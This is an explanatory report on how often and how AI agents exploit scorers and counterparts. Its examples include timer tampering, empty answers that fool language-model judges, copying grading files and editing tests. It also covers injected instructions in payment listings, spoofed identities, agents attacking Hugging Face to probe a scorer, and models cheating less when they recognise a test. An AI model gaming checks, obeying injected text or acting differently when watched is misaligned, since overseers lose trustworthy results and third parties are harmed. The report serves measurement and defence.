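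In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per job. The agents had real jobs to run, so they were overusing the queue's rule more than exploiting it. Retrying after a refusal works well for one client, but much less well when every client does it constantly.

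### Tampering with the clock

An automated scorer often measures speed by reading the clock before and after it runs the agent's code, then subtracting. If the agent's code runs inside the same program as the timer, it can replace the function that reads the clock with one that always returns the same time. The recorded time is then zero, however slow the code was.

METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, saw this in 2025 when it evaluated OpenAI's o3. One task was to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by overriding the timing functions to record a minimal runtime. Across all METR's tasks, o3 attempted some form of reward hacking in roughly 1% of runs, so the rate on a particular task can differ greatly from the average.

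An agent can make its code appear faster by changing the recorded time. Timing the code from a separate program that the agent cannot modify would prevent this. Rejecting impossibly fast results would catch the crude cases, but it might miss an agent that cut its recorded time by only a fifth.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes such reward hacking to misalignment. After monitoring the models' written reasoning, METR concluded that the models were aware that users did not want this behavior and did it anyway. This problem is harder to fix than a missing instruction.

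*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports more mixed results from tests of newer models' hacking skill. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model tested cheated some of the time, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. When researchers asked afterwards about suspicious actions, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI says may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding. Their written reasoning frequently didn't mention the cheating. In other cases the reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then went ahead. METR's conclusion therefore seems right for some episodes but too strong as a general explanation.

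One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. A model given an impossible task can only give up, report the fault or try to exploit the scorer.

Newer models also seek information about the scorer. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often this happens.

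The cheating made it very hard to say how capable the model was. METR summarises ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

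METR usually counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, but this may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

### Judges that pass near-empty answers

Answers in ordinary language are harder to grade than elapsed time is to measure, so developers often use another language model as the scorer. This *judge* receives the question, a correct reference answer and the response, and outputs yes or no. In reinforcement learning, each yes is a reward, and training makes rewarded behavior more frequent.

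*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in language-model judges that the researchers discovered when one of their training runs collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems. Its responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (pieces of words) and contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

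The researchers then tried ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges. The table shows how often each judge passed them on general factual and common-sense questions.

| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
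| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Zhao and colleagues include o1 and Claude 4 among the vulnerable systems. That is true, but the differences matter more than the label. A model in training gains from an empty opening only if the judge passes it more often than the model's honest attempts. Against Llama 3 70B, this would be so for any problem the model solves less than about two-thirds of the time. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, it would apply only to problems the model almost never solves. (On a harder set of questions, o1 did pass "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time.)

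It is less clear why a judge would pass an answer with no content. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from the judge's prompt substantially reduced the problem. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a judge that passed a gibberish response after inventing the answer "THE NUMBER IS 120" for it. These findings suggest that a judge sometimes tries to answer the question itself and credits the response with an answer it never contained, though neither study establishes this. Asking the judge to reason before deciding, or taking a majority vote over several judgements, did not reliably help and could make the problem worse.

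Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which typically announces what the solution will do without doing it, and labelled it incorrect. They then trained a new judge on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge passed almost none of the ten test responses, even though none of them were among the added examples. On ordinary answers, the smaller version's verdicts closely matched those of human graders, so the training had not simply made it reject more answers.

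*AdvJudge-Zero* reports a similar gain during training. With the original judge, one run was producing gibberish by step 167 and empty answers from step 169. The judge passed 216 wrong answers in that run, 200 of which were completely empty. Over ten runs, a hardened judge cut the average number of false passes from 655 to 42. In the run described in detail, the few that remained were coherent but incorrect mathematics, which someone skimming the results would be less likely to notice than a blank line.

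### Which weakness a model finds

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a model in training will not necessarily exploit the worst. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one it would exploit first. In the training method they used, the model writes eight answers to each problem, and training strengthens those that score above the average for their group. With 32 problems per step, that makes 256 answers. A useless answer earns rewards only if the model writes it and the judge passes it, so its *exposure* is

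exposure = 256 × (share of the model's answers) × (rate at which the judge passes it).

For example, if 2% of the answers are a lone bracket and the judge passes 60% of those, the exposure is about 3.1 rewards per step. If another 0.5% are a phrase that the judge passes 90% of the time, the phrase's exposure is about 1.2. Training should therefore favor the bracket, even though the judge passes the phrase at a higher rate.

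The model was small and rarely produced such answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 types the researchers studied, so they planted the answers in an earlier stage of training, at different rates. Twelve of the 36 main runs led to exploitation. The answer with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the answer that the judge passed most often came first in only six. In these 12 runs, exploitation typically took hold after a few hundred rewards.

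It also occurred only on hard problems. The method scales each reward by how unusual it is among the eight answers in its group. If the judge passes a share q of them, each passing answer gets a weight of √(7(1−q)/(8q)). A single passing answer gets 2.47, while six passing answers get 0.54 each. On a problem the model can rarely solve, a useless answer that the judge passes is often the only passing answer, so training reinforces it strongly.

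A judge's accuracy on honest answers was a poor guide to whether training would exploit it. One judge graded ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one. Like Braun's figure for false resignations in chess, these percentages apply only when the system is not being exploited.

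When the researchers repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one type of useless answer, the model exploited another type every time. Exposure predicted which type in three of the four runs. But a small judge called xVerify passed each planted answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no training run exploited it.

Some scorers pass answers by default. In mathematics training, models usually put the final result in a marked box so software can find it. As a check on their method, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer without a box. The model began to exploit this at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. A strict checker that fails every unboxed answer can reject correct ones. When the researchers compared such a checker with a person's grading of 200 responses, the two disagreed on five, all of which were correct answers outside a box.

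### Acting on the wrong person's orders

Agents have to decide whose messages to act on, and many rely on a name that the sender chose. For *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents email, chat accounts and control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner with authority over it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents in any way they could.

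Shapira and colleagues list identity spoofing among the vulnerabilities they found. They distinguish the identity that a chat program displays from verified authority. An agent that treats the displayed name as proof makes the same assumption as a program that accepts an email's sender address without checking it.

Agents sometimes followed instructions from people who weren't their owners and didn't pretend to be. One researcher, Natalie, asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. She then asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but after more pressure it proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail.

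Asking for confirmation before a drastic step is a good rule, but here anyone in the conversation could confirm, when only the owner should have been able to. Asking twice made no difference because both questions went to someone other than the owner.

The study shows that such failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often, and its setup went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent. People did the exploiting in these cases, but another agent could have sent the same messages.

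### Paying the wrong seller

The stakes rise when agents can spend money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of rules for purchases by agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains how it proves that the user agreed to a purchase:

1. The user signs an open *mandate*, a digital statement of what the agent may buy and within what limits.
2. The agent finds a seller and fills a cart, and the seller signs the checkout.
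3. A closed mandate approves that cart. A cryptographic fingerprint ties it to the signed checkout, so nobody can reuse it for another one.

This protects well against a seller that invents an order or an agent that denies having placed one. But AP2 relies on other protocols for finding sellers and exchanging messages, and weaknesses in those protocols can affect purchases made through AP2. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, reports that agents build payments from the descriptions in online listings without authenticating who is behind them. An agent misled by a false listing could present a valid mandate for a purchase from an impostor.

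*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) examined AP2, CoralOS and Fetch.ai's uAgents for such vulnerabilities. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* ("Your AI agent may send money to the wrong place"), reports that the study found 33. CoralOS accepted service listings without checking their digital signatures and trusted whatever payment address a remote server returned. Together with a third flaw, this let an attacker redirect a payment. uAgents looked up other agents' addresses in a central directory but did not confirm that an address belonged to the right agent.

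AP2's sample software had a timing weakness. A payment token should work only once, so the software checked that a token was unused before accepting it. If two requests arrived almost together, both could pass the check before either one marked the token as used.

A better language model does not fix flaws like these, because they are in the software around the model. In the tests, attacks on the software succeeded every time, except for those that needed precise timing. The success of attacks on the model's judgement varied by model. In 1,440 trials, a payment service's description contained a malicious instruction. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always followed it, GPT-4o followed it in 68% of attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Claude 3 Haiku is an older and smaller model, so training seems to matter more than size.

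The study also proposes a protective layer between agents and payment services. The layer checks the signatures on listings, links each payment address to a confirmed participant and ensures that each payment happens only once. In tests, it completely stopped four of five classes of software attack, but it could not fully prevent secrets from leaking through the web addresses of requests.

### A check that the scorer did not make

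In all these cases, the exploiters that succeeded roughly understood the other system's rule. In July 2026, a large group of agents misunderstood such a rule. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and some of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

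Within hours of first making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. The scorer did not check how answers were obtained, but the agents had concluded from a paper about the test that it would also read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had used an unintended route, so they kept working.

For several days the agents looked for ways to make their work appear legitimate. They tried to tamper with the record of their actions, the test's target programs and the scoring. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra expressed surprise at "how obsessively and in how much detail they think about the scorer".

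If the agents had understood the scorer's real rule, they could apparently have submitted the answers and passed. OpenAI would then have had a set of false test results, but the agents might not have attacked another company. They treated the check they imagined as a second rule to defeat rather than a reason to work honestly. Because that check did not exist, they could not have learned how to satisfy it from any evidence about the scorer.

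## How often do AI agents do this?

An exploit rate is the number of runs in which an agent exploited its counterpart's decision rule, divided by the number in which it could have. If an agent had the chance in 100 of 1,000 runs and took it in 20, the rate is 20%. Dividing by all 1,000 runs gives 2%, which mostly reflects how rarely the agent had the chance.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) rightly calculates its rate of selfish lies using only the scenarios that allow such a lie. In its games, players announce a move, such as how many fish they will catch, and then choose their actual move. The games are simple enough for a program to work out in advance which scenarios allow a selfish lie. With a real online service, a researcher would first have to know the service's rule to tell whether the agent had a chance to exploit it.

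Nobody seems to have published a count of how often AI agents exploit resignation thresholds, timeouts or fallback defaults, though one may exist. Several benchmarks log resignations, timeouts or illegal moves. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), resignation ended 18.4% of the Chinese chess games that language models failed to win with the board in view, and 40.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *LLM CHESS* (2025) recorded four timeouts in six games by OpenAI's o4-mini, even with a 60-minute limit. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) counts a model's illegal moves in the board game Ludo before a fallback rule replaces them. These events aren't necessarily exploits, because a program can resign when it is losing or time out when it is slow. To count exploits, a study would have to show that the opponent caused the event and that the condition the rule was meant to detect was false.

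*LegalSim* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. It scores how much simulated litigants run up the other side's costs, fill its calendar and press for a settlement with a weak case, and it flags an episode as exploitative at a score of 0.6. The language model averaged more than 10 and was flagged in all 60 episodes, under both strict and permissive judges, so the flag can't distinguish exploitation from ordinary hard-fought litigation.

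In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted the opportunities themselves, so they knew every run contained one. They had 12 models play text games with access to a mock file system. In the two-player games, one hidden file revealed the opponent's instructions, and another let the agent insert text into what the opponent read each turn. The models read the instructions in 17.5% of runs on average and inserted text in 3.8%. Each of these runs consisted of three games in a row.

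Only the inserted text acts on the opponent, so 3.8% is the more relevant figure. It comes mostly from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which inserted text in 31.4% of runs. The other eleven models averaged 1.3%, and seven of them never did it. These rates include all attempts, whether or not the opponent changed its play.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

The closest measure that covers defaults and timeouts is about agents exploiting automated scorers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on office-like computer work: cleaning data and training a model on it, searching logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each agent had a command line, Python and 15 minutes per task. Thaman left grading scripts and other revealing files where the agents could access them, as many public benchmarks do. Every task had an honest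 solution, and the instructions did not mention monitoring.

Thaman sorted exploits into six categories.

| Category | What counts |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Taking answers from files that are not part of the task |
| Tampering | Changing the code or settings that measure the work |
| Sequence manipulation | Skipping required steps or forging their results |
| Proxy gaming | Getting past a weak check of the output, for instance by exploiting its default values |
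| Special-casing | Writing code that works only on the visible tests |
| Denial of evaluation | Disrupting the grading, for instance by forcing a timeout or a crash |

In one run, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It found a folder of grading data and copied the answers, which took two steps instead of about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the script meant to check that training had taken place and saw that the script only confirmed that a model file existed. It then submitted invented scores and an empty file.

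Thaman also illustrates a forced timeout, using an example reconstructed from patterns in the runs rather than taken from an actual run. An agent has to repair 47 failing tests, and the scorer leaves out any run that exceeds 120 seconds. The agent writes code that keeps trying to reach a missing database and waits longer after each failure. The ninth wait takes the run past the limit, so the agent gets an "incomplete" instead of a low score. In the benchmark itself such attempts earned nothing, but Thaman still counted them as exploits.

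The table shows the share of runs with at least one exploit. The hard variants offered the same opportunities to cheat but had tighter limits, more hidden checks and two to ten times as much data.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
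| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Each model did 40 independent runs, ten per type of work, plus 35 chains of linked tasks. Thaman scored the six steps of each task separately, which makes 240 observations, or 275 with the chains. That total fits the published confidence intervals, and 40 runs would be too few to support a rate of 0.6%. If a model showed no exploits in 275 observations, its true rate on tasks like these is at most 1.3% with 95% confidence, compared with a limit of 8.8% for 40 observations.

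The rates for single types of work are harder to reconcile with the sample. DeepSeek-V3's rate on data tasks was 0.4%, but a single exploit in 60 steps would be 1.7%. Some weighting may explain this, though Thaman doesn't describe any. The large gaps between models are much more reliable than these small rates.

Sequence manipulation made up 31% of exploits. In Thaman's text, leakage is second with 24%, but in a chart caption, tampering is second with 19%. If all three shares are correct, the other three categories, which include parser defaults and forced timeouts, make up the remaining 26%. The 13 headline rates average 4.6%, so these three categories would account for about 1% of runs. The true figure could be higher, because a run that fit several categories got only one main label, and the labelling rule ranked proxy gaming and special-casing last.

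### Longer chains, harder tasks and better defences

Each task in the chains needed the results of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and moderately more common in chains of three or four. The rate jumped at five tasks and then levelled off. Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first that the scorer checks against hidden data, so the agent can no longer confirm that its own work is right.

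This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. Each of the 13 models did five chains of each length, for a total of 65 chains at each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five represents about five chains. A longer chain also gives the agent more chances to cheat. An agent that cheated on 1.7% of steps, regardless of their position, would cheat at least once in about 8% of five-step chains.

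The evidence on difficulty is stronger, because the exploit rate was higher on hard tasks for all 13 models. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, so the shortcut saved more work on hard tasks. Roth and colleagues found the same tendency when they cut the number of guesses in a word game or added disks to a puzzle. The two Claude models with no exploits on standard tasks had a few on hard ones, though Thaman cautions that neither increase is statistically significant by itself.

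Thaman then tested four defences on the same tasks.

| Defence | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names and codes that later steps must carry forward | 5.2% |
| Checks that each step really took place | 4.4% |
| No access to files outside the task | 4.1% |
| Scorer outside the agent's reach, with strict rules for output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together they cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%. Agents completed 82.8% of tasks with the defences and 83.2% without, so honest work hardly suffered. (The starting rate of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the headline rates, which suggests that this comparison used a different mix of tasks.)

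Part of the reduction is automatic, because the defences removed chances to cheat, such as a folder the agents could otherwise have read. The agents may have been just as willing to take any chances that remained. This makes little difference to someone who runs a service, but it matters a lot for predicting how the same agents would behave on a service without such defences.

### Did reinforcement learning cause the difference?

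DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were trained from the same base model, V3 mainly by imitating example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the scorer in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%).

This comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning made R1-Zero cheat, because the two models differ in all their training after the base model. V3 was trained on examples that R1-Zero was not, and these may have taught it to follow instructions. If so, R1-Zero's lack of those examples partly explains the gap. The base model's exploit rate would help separate the two explanations, but Thaman did not test it and therefore calls the result an association. Models that rely more on reinforcement learning also had higher exploit rates at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though they differ in other ways too.

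*Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) reports a controlled experiment, which gives better evidence of a cause. Qwen3-4B, a small model, trained on programming problems and could also earn the reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests. It learned to do this in every run, within about 80 to 100 steps, and afterwards cheated 79% of the time. A comparison model trained without the loophole. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce reward hacking when the training environment rewards it.

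The nonprofit research group EleutherAI assembled about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, and its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was harder than expected to get models to learn to cheat. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another, and that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models do so more readily. A single loophole that works on every problem is probably much easier to learn than 26 that each work on a few.

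### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided the problem of detecting exploits by making honest success impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, they changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the instructions. One function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test expects 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and not to edit the tests, so any program that passes must have cheated.

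Some models edited the tests anyway. Others redefined what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded, or had the program recognise the test's input and return the wrong answer that the test required. Models also counted how often the test had called the function and changed the answer accordingly.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software repairs. On another set, where the altered tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3 49%. On Thaman's benchmark, o3 cheated 11.8% of the time, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the gap between the two benchmarks.

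The rates are higher mainly because an honest agent in ImpossibleBench can only fail. Agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests they had failed, which kept up the pressure to cheat. When agents could stop and ask for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. So much of the OpenAI models' cheating depended on having no honest alternative to failing, whereas Thaman's agents had one.

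ImpossibleBench, by Zhong and colleagues, counts only successful cheats, while Thaman's benchmark also counts failed attempts. Including them would raise the ImpossibleBench rates further.

The prompt's wording mattered even more than the option to stop. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The loosest prompt told models to follow the specification and also to "pass all tests". They couldn't do both, so some of what the benchmark counts as cheating under that prompt is a choice between conflicting instructions. The strict prompt removed that conflict, and o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

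### Figures for newer models

Developers publish some rates in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The online summary *Reward Hacking* covers Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested the model on tasks that were again impossible, with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Task | Model | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
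| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The newer model did better on every measure, but it still cheated on a fifth of the impossible programming problems after being told not to, which is a high rate. These figures are comparable with ImpossibleBench's but not with Thaman's.

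OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. This is progress, but the remaining risk depends on how often Sol was flagged, which the ratio doesn't show. The flags also cover behaviour other than exploiting a scorer.

Outside researchers have tested Google's somewhat older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 20.2% across the four kinds of hack Roth and colleagues planted. Most of that came from the two-player games.

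*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an outside test of two of Anthropic's latest models, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the benchmark's environments, and only two had a substantial number of cases.

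### What distorts these rates

The choice of tasks can affect the measured rate of cheating more than the choice of model. Zhong and colleagues altered two sets of tasks in the same way, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs but 2.9% of the short programming problems. Researchers who study cheating choose tasks that provoke it, so their averages do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Easy tasks lead to underestimates, as with the two Claude models that cheated on 0% of Thaman's standard tasks.

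Some figures also count intentions or first steps as acts. Roth and colleagues flag an agent as soon as it reads a hidden file, whether or not it uses the contents. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, in which the agent had only listed a folder. Interviews are even weaker evidence of what agents do. The GPT-4o sellers in the simulated market all said they would cheat in the last round, but most of their sales were honest.

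Detectors, on the other hand, can miss exploits. Thaman used fixed rules, such as flagging any change to a protected file, and a new exploit may break none of them. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but a sample that small can't rule out exploits in as many as 7% of unflagged runs, which is more than the average rate the benchmark reported.

Language models that monitor other models do well on simple cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that such a monitor was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and that adding hidden tests helped only slightly. In ImpossibleBench, where the researchers knew that every passing program had cheated, monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software repairs. If a monitor catches half of all cheats and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate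 of 10%.

Reading the agent's reasoning helps, but 28% of the exploits by Thaman's models with visible reasoning came without a stated rationale. Agents can also fool human reviewers. When peralice skimmed the runs the grader had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had claimed to use different numbers from the ones in its code.

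The newest models may behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that better detectors can't solve. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a single environment, which peralice chose because an earlier experiment suggested that the line would be revealing, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

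Anthropic checks its models' internal activity for the same tendency. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity suggested that it believed it was being tested and that this belief affected a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the card gives little information about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

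Tests could greatly understate how often a model cheats in real work if it behaves better when it recognises a test. If a model recognises 43% of tests and never cheats in those, a 5% cheating rate across all test runs means that it cheats in 8.8% of the runs it takes for real work (5 divided by 0.57). Its cheating rate in real work could be lower than 8.8% if it also mistakes some of that work for a test.

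OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness limits what its alignment results show about GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra recognised tests more often and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. That seems right for the newest models. Test awareness affects the rates for older models less, but many users have already replaced those models.

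### How a low rate adds up

An agent that trades or makes bookings for someone may deal with thousands of counterparts. If it exploits each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it exploits at least one of n counterparts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Exploit rate | Source of the rate | 10 dealings | 100 dealings | 1,000 dealings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Invented | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
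| 0.8% | Thaman, with all defences | 7.7% | 55.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.3% | Upper limit for Thaman's models with no exploits | 12.3% | 73.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 6.5% | Thaman, without defences | 48.9% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Even a model that exploited no one in 275 observations could quite possibly exploit someone within 100 dealings, if each gave it an opportunity like those in the benchmark.

The formula assumes that one exploit doesn't make another more likely, which is probably wrong. When Roth and colleagues let models play ten word games in a row and remember the earlier ones, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. If exploits cluster like this, fewer sessions will contain any, but those that do will contain more. For example, if 0.8% of dealings are exploits on average and each is independent, ten sessions of 100 dealings will almost certainly include at least one exploit,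 and about eight in all. If instead 0.8% of sessions consist entirely of exploits and the rest contain none, there is only a 7.7% chance of seeing any in ten sessions, but each affected session will contain 100.

Agents can also influence one another, as they did when about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Testing agents one at a time may therefore miss the worst cases.

Most real dealings will offer no exploitable rule, which lowers the total amount of exploitation. But in the invented example, one exploiting request in about 500 (0.2%) cancelled what the seller saved by quoting an old price after a timeout. If every buyer's agent could cause the timeout and did so in 0.8% of requests, the seller would lose four times what it saved. At that rate, quoting the old price would save the seller money overall only if fewer than a quarter of requests came from agents able to cause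 the timeout.

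## When is it fair to use another system's rule against it?

On the *owner's-risk view*, if a few buyers' agents make the seller's default unprofitable, the seller should bear the loss, because whoever deploys a decision rule accepts how it responds to any permitted move. On the *owner's-intent view*, a buyer who causes a response the owner plainly did not intend is guilty of deception or abuse, even if no rule forbids the move.

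Whether a tactic harms others isn't enough to choose between these views. Fair contests also have losers, and Deep Maize actually raised its rivals' profits by blocking suppliers in the trading contest.

### The case for each view

The owner's-risk view makes owners bear the loss because they can see and change their own rules. The seller knows why its program sometimes quotes last month's price, and can make it refuse to quote a price instead. A buyer's agent may see only an offer of $80, which could just as well be a clearance price. If a sale were binding only when the seller privately intended the price, buyers couldn't rely on low prices, and sellers could cancel any deal that turned out badly. Bearing the loss also gives owners a reason to fix their rules.

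The owner's-intent view starts from the reason such rules exist. A trigger is evidence a seller can get with little effort, and honest customers benefit when the seller relies on it, because they still get a quote during an outage. A buyer who fakes the evidence takes that benefit and leaves others to face the extra checks or refusals that follow. The owner's carelessness doesn't change this, just as an unlocked shop door doesn't make the stock free. If it would be wrong to trick a human clerk into charging $80, it is hard to see why tricking a program into doing so would be acceptable.

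### A bluff and a timeout

Poker is a problem for the owner's-intent view. The owner of a program that folds to large bets wants it to fold to strong hands, so every successful bluff gets a response the owner did not intend. Yet hardly anyone thinks bluffing is unfair. A defender of the view can answer that anyone who enters a program in a poker game has agreed to face bluffs. That seems right, but then fairness depends more on what the owner accepted by joining the game than on what the owner wanted from one rule.

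Poker players agree to be misled about each other's cards, but that agreement doesn't cover disabling an opponent's software. A player who typed a bet in a format that crashed the opposing program, then collected the pot, could not defend this as a kind of bluff.

The owner's-risk view is harder to defend when the buyer causes the timeout. This buyer can't claim that it mistook the error for a clearance sale, since it produced the low price itself by sending a request too large for the database. Making the seller bear the loss also affects other customers, because the seller will probably start refusing quotes during any timeout, including one caused by a real outage. A repair can also create a new weakness, as the ban on early passing did for KataGo.

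Both the bluff and the oversized request are permitted. Poker players know about bluffing and allow for it, but the site accepts requests of any length only because nobody thought to limit them.

### Real trades against a predictable program

Courts have faced the same disagreement, mostly in financial markets. In Norway, two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently worked out how a trading program run by the American firm Timber Hill reacted to their orders. Information Age reports that Larsen found the program easy to predict after trading with it a few times.

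The weakness was reportedly that the program moved its prices as much after a tiny trade as after a large one. Suppose, for example, that it offers to buy a share at 9.90 kroner and sell at 10.00, and raises both prices by 0.10 each time someone buys from it.

1. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 10.00.
2. The trader makes three more purchases of ten shares each, at 10.10, 10.20 and 10.30. The program now offers to buy at 10.30.
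3. The trader sells all 1,030 shares at that price. They cost 10,306 kroner and fetch 10,609, a profit of 303.

The program treats each purchase as a sign of demand. In this example, the last three purchases are there only to raise the price.

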